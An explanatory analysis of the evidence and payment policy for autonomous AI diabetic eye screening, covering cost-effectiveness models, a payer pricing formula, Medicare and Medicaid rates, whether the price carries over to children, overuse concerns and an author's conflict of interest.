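Members of the team have since modeled outcomes over five years, but only for adults. Channa, Wolf and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening in preventing vision loss from diabetes*, estimated that 1,535 of every 100,000 adults with diabetes would have vision loss at five years with AI screening, compared with 1,625 with referral and 1,637 with no screening. They assumed that 95% of patients would accept an AI exam and only 20% a separate eye exam, and they did not count costs. If every patient followed their treatment, the AI figure would fall to 1,167, a much larger improvement than the one from switching to AI. Ahmed, Abramoff and Lehmann (2026), in *Five-year cost-effectiveness of AI for adult diabetic eye exams*, added costs and a third option, teleophthalmology, in which specialists read the images remotely. With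 AI, 7.5 to 8 times as many patients started treatment as with referral. But for a large health system willing to pay $800 per patient over five years, referral was the most cost-effective option at every patient volume tested. At $3,500, AI was the most cost-effective, but only at sites with more than 1,393 patients. Neither model can show whether AI screening is cost-effective for young people, because diabetic eye disease is far more common in adults. Channa and colleagues assumed that 22% of adults already had early retinopathy, compared with the 4.2% of young patients who had any retinopathy in SEE.

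## How are the studies used to argue for paying for AI?

The 2020 model left out the cost of providing the AI exam, which insurers usually pay in the United States. In a 2022 paper, Abràmoff and colleagues proposed a way to decide how much insurers should pay for medical AI, using the AI eye exam as a worked example. They cite the 2020 pediatric study to show that such AI is worth having, but they do not use it to calculate their price.

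### Where the 2020 study comes in

Abràmoff and colleagues first cite the 2020 study to support their statement that evidence is growing for the benefits of FDA-regulated AI. The study is weak evidence for this because it is a model, not a trial, and the FDA has not authorized the system for the age group it modeled. The ACCESS trial would have been a better choice, but it came out two years later. In the same sentence, they also cite the 2020 study, along with the SEE Study, as evidence that AI can do harm, particularly when unregulated. Neither study examined unregulated AI, so this looks like a mistake in the reference numbers.

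They cite the study a third time when they define value. They consider an AI service valuable if insurers, patients, clinicians and society find it useful. This includes better health, easier access to care, clinicians' satisfaction and any later savings. The 2020 study is relevant to access because the AI exam found four or five times as many cases as referral did. But it covers only one year, so it doesn't estimate later savings.

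### How the framework arrives at a price

The 2022 paper weighs five possible bases for a price:

| Basis | What the payer would pay | The authors' view |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | As much as the exam saves in later costs | Unlikely to save money |
| Substitution | The current price of the same service from a human | Unlikely to save money |
| Marginal cost | The cost of examining one more patient | Developers could not recover their investment |
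| Total cost of ownership | Development and running costs | Only the wealthiest health systems could afford it |
| Access maximizing value | Current spending, spread over every patient who needs the exam | Preferred |

The problem with the cost-effectiveness basis is that the price of an exam can cancel out its savings. If an exam prevents $100 of later costs and the developer charges $100 for it, patients may be healthier, but the payer has saved nothing.

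It is consistent to cite a cost-effectiveness study and then set the price some other way, but it means that even serious errors in the 2020 results wouldn't change the price. Abràmoff had already presented an early version of the framework at a congressional briefing in May 2019, 17 months before the pediatric study came out.

The preferred method starts from what payers already spend. Suppose that n patients need an exam, that a share c of them get one, and that the payer spends v_c on each. Total spending is n × c × v_c. If AI examined all n patients at a price of v_e, spending would be n × v_e. Setting the two totals equal and canceling n gives

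v_e = v_c × c.

At this price, the payer spends as much as before, and everyone gets an exam. The authors call it a lower bound because payers might be willing to spend more than they do now.

For Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, they set v_c at $175, the median payment for an eye exam in 2015, and c at 0.3. The formula gives $52.50, which they round up to about $55. The company used that figure to guide both its charge per patient and the design of the product. A more expensive camera would have made the software easier to develop but pushed the cost of each exam above the target.

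The 30% figure is at the low end of the plausible range. Parikh and Helmchen (2022), in *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine*, put the share of Medicare patients with diabetes who get high-quality screening at 30–60%. At 60%, the formula would have given $105, so a company seeking the highest price it could defend would have used a higher figure than 30%.

### What Medicare pays

In May 2019, the American Medical Association's coding panel created CPT 92229, the billing code for a retinal exam analyzed automatically at the point of care. Medicare set national values for it starting in January 2022, at $45–$64 per exam depending on location and other factors. The company's figure of $55 is almost exactly in the middle of that range.

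This agreement is weaker support for the formula than it seems. Medicare usually bases a payment on the physician's work, liability insurance and practice expense (equipment, supplies and staff). An autonomous exam involves little or no physician work, so Medicare counts the software as a practice expense. The law firm WSGR says this approach generally leads to low payment. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, Medicare prices such direct expenses from suppliers' invoices. If the company's invoices already reflected its $55 target, its own pricing may have helped produce the rate.

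Medicare's national payment for the exam in 2026 is $46.76, near the bottom of the 2022 range, according to Corcoran Consulting Group's *Ophthalmic Imaging CPT Codes and Payment Data* (2026). A clinic that paid $55 per exam for the software would lose money on every Medicare patient. The rate will probably drop again in 2027 because Medicare is cutting the conversion factor, the dollar amount it multiplies by each service's score. *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026) reports a cut from about $33.40 to $32.63. If the code's score stays the same, Medicare will pay about $45.70 for the exam.

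Payment in hospital clinics may change more. In July 2026, Medicare proposed an interim payment policy for what it now wants to call "software as a medical service". Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service* describes the policy as a step toward one consistent payment method. The proposal would move 21 codes, including the one for retinal AI, to a new payment track in 2027, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026).

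The 2022 paper doesn't compare the AI exam with having a physician read the retinal photographs remotely. Medicare pays $30.39 for remote reading, about a third less than for the automated exam. A clinic can take the photographs during a routine visit, so remote reading, like the AI exam, saves the patient an extra appointment. The AI exam has the advantage of giving a result before the patient leaves. But the paper's worked example compares it only with the $175 in-person exam, and $55 is a much less attractive price when the alternative is about $30.

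### Does the price carry over to children?

Medicare covers very few young people. Most have private insurance or Medicaid, and Medicaid matters most here because it covered most of the patients in ACCESS who had never been examined.

PayerPrice, which compiles published payment rates, lists a median Medicaid payment of $36.99 for the AI exam's billing code across eight states, about a fifth below Medicare's. Its averages for four major payers range from about $52 to $102. A clinic therefore earns more from the AI exam when its patients have good private insurance, but the patients who miss their eye exams are more often on Medicaid.

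Abramoff, Dai and Zou (2024) write in *Scaling Adoption of Medical AI*, an article in *NEJM AI*, that Medicaid coverage of the exam "has become widely available". But use in children is off-label, so a state could cover the billing code for adults and refuse claims for children. A pediatric clinic would need to ask its state's Medicaid program whether it covers the exam for children.

The formula itself works for any age group. Here it is with the $172 exam cost from the 2025 pediatric model and several adherence rates for young people:

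| Adherence | Source of the rate | Price from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2020 model | $34 |
| 22% | ACCESS, over six months | $38 |
| 35% | Low end of actual rates | $60 |
| 52% | Apparent assumption of the 2025 model | $89 |
| 72% | High end of actual rates | $124 |

These are illustrations, since $172 is a cost to health systems and not a payment from insurers. Still, they show that the $55 figure is a poor guide to pricing for children. Depending on the adherence rate a payer assumes, the price that seems right could be well below the Medicare rate or more than double it.

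The formula gives the highest price where AI helps least. In a rough projection from the 2020 results for type 1 diabetes, the AI exam finds 24 more cases per 1,000 patients than referral at 20% adherence, but only 8 more at 72%. Yet the formula allows almost four times as much per exam at 72%. A price based on health benefits would be higher at 20%. The formula is therefore better understood as a spending limit than as a measure of what the exam is worth.

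Even as a spending limit, the framework is incomplete, because it leaves out the cost of follow-up visits to an eye care professional for patients flagged by the software. Abràmoff and colleagues excluded such downstream effects on the grounds that payers have other ways to adjust for them. In young people these costs could be large. With the accuracy measured in SEE and a prevalence of 5%, the software would flag about 240 of every 1,000 patients. If 64% of those, the same share as in ACCESS, went for a $172 visit, follow-up would cost about $26,500. At 20% adherence, the payer now spends $34,400 on eye exams for these 1,000 patients. With AI, it would spend the same amount on AI exams plus $26,500 on follow-up, for a total of $60,900.

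Some of that extra money would go toward confirming real disease, which is the purpose of screening. But the claim that everyone could be examined for the same total cost is wrong.

A diabetes clinic would need far more patients to cover its costs than the 2025 model's break-even point of 241 patients a year. The model credits the health system with the money it saves on referrals, but a clinic that never paid for those eye visits doesn't save that money. The earlier reconstruction of the model put fixed costs at about $17,800 a year and other costs at about $16 per patient. If 95% of patients take the exam and the clinic receives $46.76 per exam, it needs roughly 620 patients a year. At the Medicaid median payment of $36.99, it needs about 915.

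### Cost-effectiveness as a condition of payment

In the 2024 article, Abràmoff, Dai and Zou argue that an AI system should have to show real-world effectiveness in improving patients' health, health equity, clinicians' productivity and cost-effectiveness before anyone pays for it. They write that many of the 692 systems the FDA had authorized by then did not meet all of these criteria. They cite the ACCESS trial as evidence that autonomous eye exams improve equity and adherence, but they describe its patients as being in primary care, when the trial took place in pediatric diabetes clinics.

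The studies don't specify whose costs should count or how much a payer should be willing to spend, and whether AI is worth paying for can depend on both. In the 2020 study, families paid only $25–$31 per extra case of retinopathy found in type 1 diabetes. If an insurer paid $46.76 for each AI exam and a third of patients took it (the uptake the 2020 results seem to imply), the exam fees alone would come to about $650 per extra case. That may still be a fair price, but showing that the exams are cost-effective for families doesn't establish that.

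Evidence is not enough on their account, because a product that nobody pays for will disappear. Their example is Pear Therapeutics, a well-funded developer of therapeutic software that had regulatory approvals and ample evidence of benefit but went bankrupt in 2023 for lack of reimbursement. Most of the article compares two ways to avoid this:

- **Fee-for-service** pays a set amount for each exam, as CPT 92229 does. Clinics can easily predict what they will earn, but developers may spend years getting a code and a price.
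- **Value-based payment** rewards a clinic or health system for results across its patients. Getting the AI exam to count toward existing quality measures was faster than getting a fee for it, but the income is harder to predict.

To meet a Medicare quality measure known as MIPS 117, a health system has to get annual eye exams for at least 80% of its patients with diabetes. A system with 1,000 such patients, 400 of whom already have exams, would reach 70% if AI added 300 more. That is still 100 exams short, and the system would typically earn nothing for the improvement, so a system that expects to fall just short has little reason to start.

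When value-based payment does arrive, it could bring in up to ten times as much per patient as the fee, a California health center told Abràmoff. That figure comes from a private communication from one clinic, so it may not be typical. The pediatric studies have little bearing on this income, since the measure covers patients aged 18 to 75.

Some health systems instead get a fixed sum per patient to cover all care. The 2025 model fits these systems best, because they pay for eye visits out of that sum and save money when fewer patients need one. But Abràmoff, Dai and Zou note that few providers are paid this way.

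### The overuse objection

The usual complaint about paying per exam is that clinics will do too many. Parikh and Helmchen argue that AI makes this more likely than older devices did, because software can run on large numbers of patients at little extra cost and without a clinician deciding each time. They expect overuse when the fee is higher than the value of the patient's benefit and the clinician's saved time combined. Running costs will fall as computing gets cheaper, so a fee that is reasonable now may become too generous unless payers keep cutting it.

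Companies market the exam as a source of income. AEYE Health, which makes a competing system, tells primary care practices that they earn nothing from a traditional referral and about $45–$55 on average from an automated exam.

In young people, overuse would probably mean examining patients too often, such as every year for patients with type 1 diabetes who need an exam only every two years. For 1,000 patients over four years, yearly exams would cost $187,000 at the 2026 Medicare rate, compared with $93,500 for exams every other year. If 5% of patients have disease that needs referral and specificity stays the same as in SEE, yearly exams would also produce about 800 false alarms instead of 400.

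A payer can prevent much of this by covering exams only as often as the guidelines recommend, and Parikh and Helmchen accept that coverage rules can help limit overuse. They also concede that paying too little for a new technology can discourage uses that would improve health and save money later. For children with diabetes, too few exams is a bigger problem today than too many, and at current rates a small pediatric clinic would lose money by offering the AI exam.

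One alternative Parikh and Helmchen discuss is to pay nothing extra for AI and let health systems buy it when it saves them money. This seems a poor fit for pediatric eye screening, because AI saves a health system least where patients most often miss their eye exams, so the clinics that most need the software would be the least likely to buy it.

PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), a report on a workshop with health systems, insurers, developers and investors, concludes that under the current system, per-service fees will inflate costs, while quality bonuses and fixed budgets give too little reason to adopt AI. The participants wanted payers to start with rates high enough to encourage adoption, lower them as use grows, and tie payment to results.

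Their main example was the treatment of high blood pressure, where a payer can measure success within months. Success is harder to measure in eye screening, since severe vision loss is rare in young people and takes years to develop. But a payer could hold back part of the fee until a flagged patient has seen a specialist. A flat fee per exam gives clinics no financial reason to follow up with flagged patients who don't go.

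### The conflict of interest

Abràmoff stands to gain if insurers pay for these exams, and he has helped write both the evidence and the argument for payment. He and his colleagues disclose this conflict of interest and a similar one for another author, Juli Goldstein. In their defense, they say the other five authors come from the professional and payer side and have no financial or other interest in any AI that receives payment.

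This is a reasonable safeguard for a policy argument, since co-authors without a stake can object to unfair reasoning. It does much less to safeguard the evidence that the argument relies on. Abràmoff co-wrote the 2020 study that the framework cites as proof of benefit. In the 2024 article, Abràmoff and Dai made cost-effectiveness a condition of payment, and a year later both co-authored the pediatric model that could help meet that condition.

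The conflict of interest doesn't seem to have pushed every number in the company's favor. The 30% adherence rate behind the $55 price and the 20% rate in the 2020 model's base case are both cautious choices. In the 2026 adult model, which Abràmoff also co-wrote, referral was better value in some scenarios.

The pricing formula is also easy to check, because anyone can look up what Medicare pays for an eye exam and try another adherence rate. The inputs to the pediatric models are harder to check, especially the claim that eye care professionals detect only a third of cases. A state Medicaid program deciding whether to cover the exam for children would benefit from having someone outside the group rerun the models with the program's own figures.
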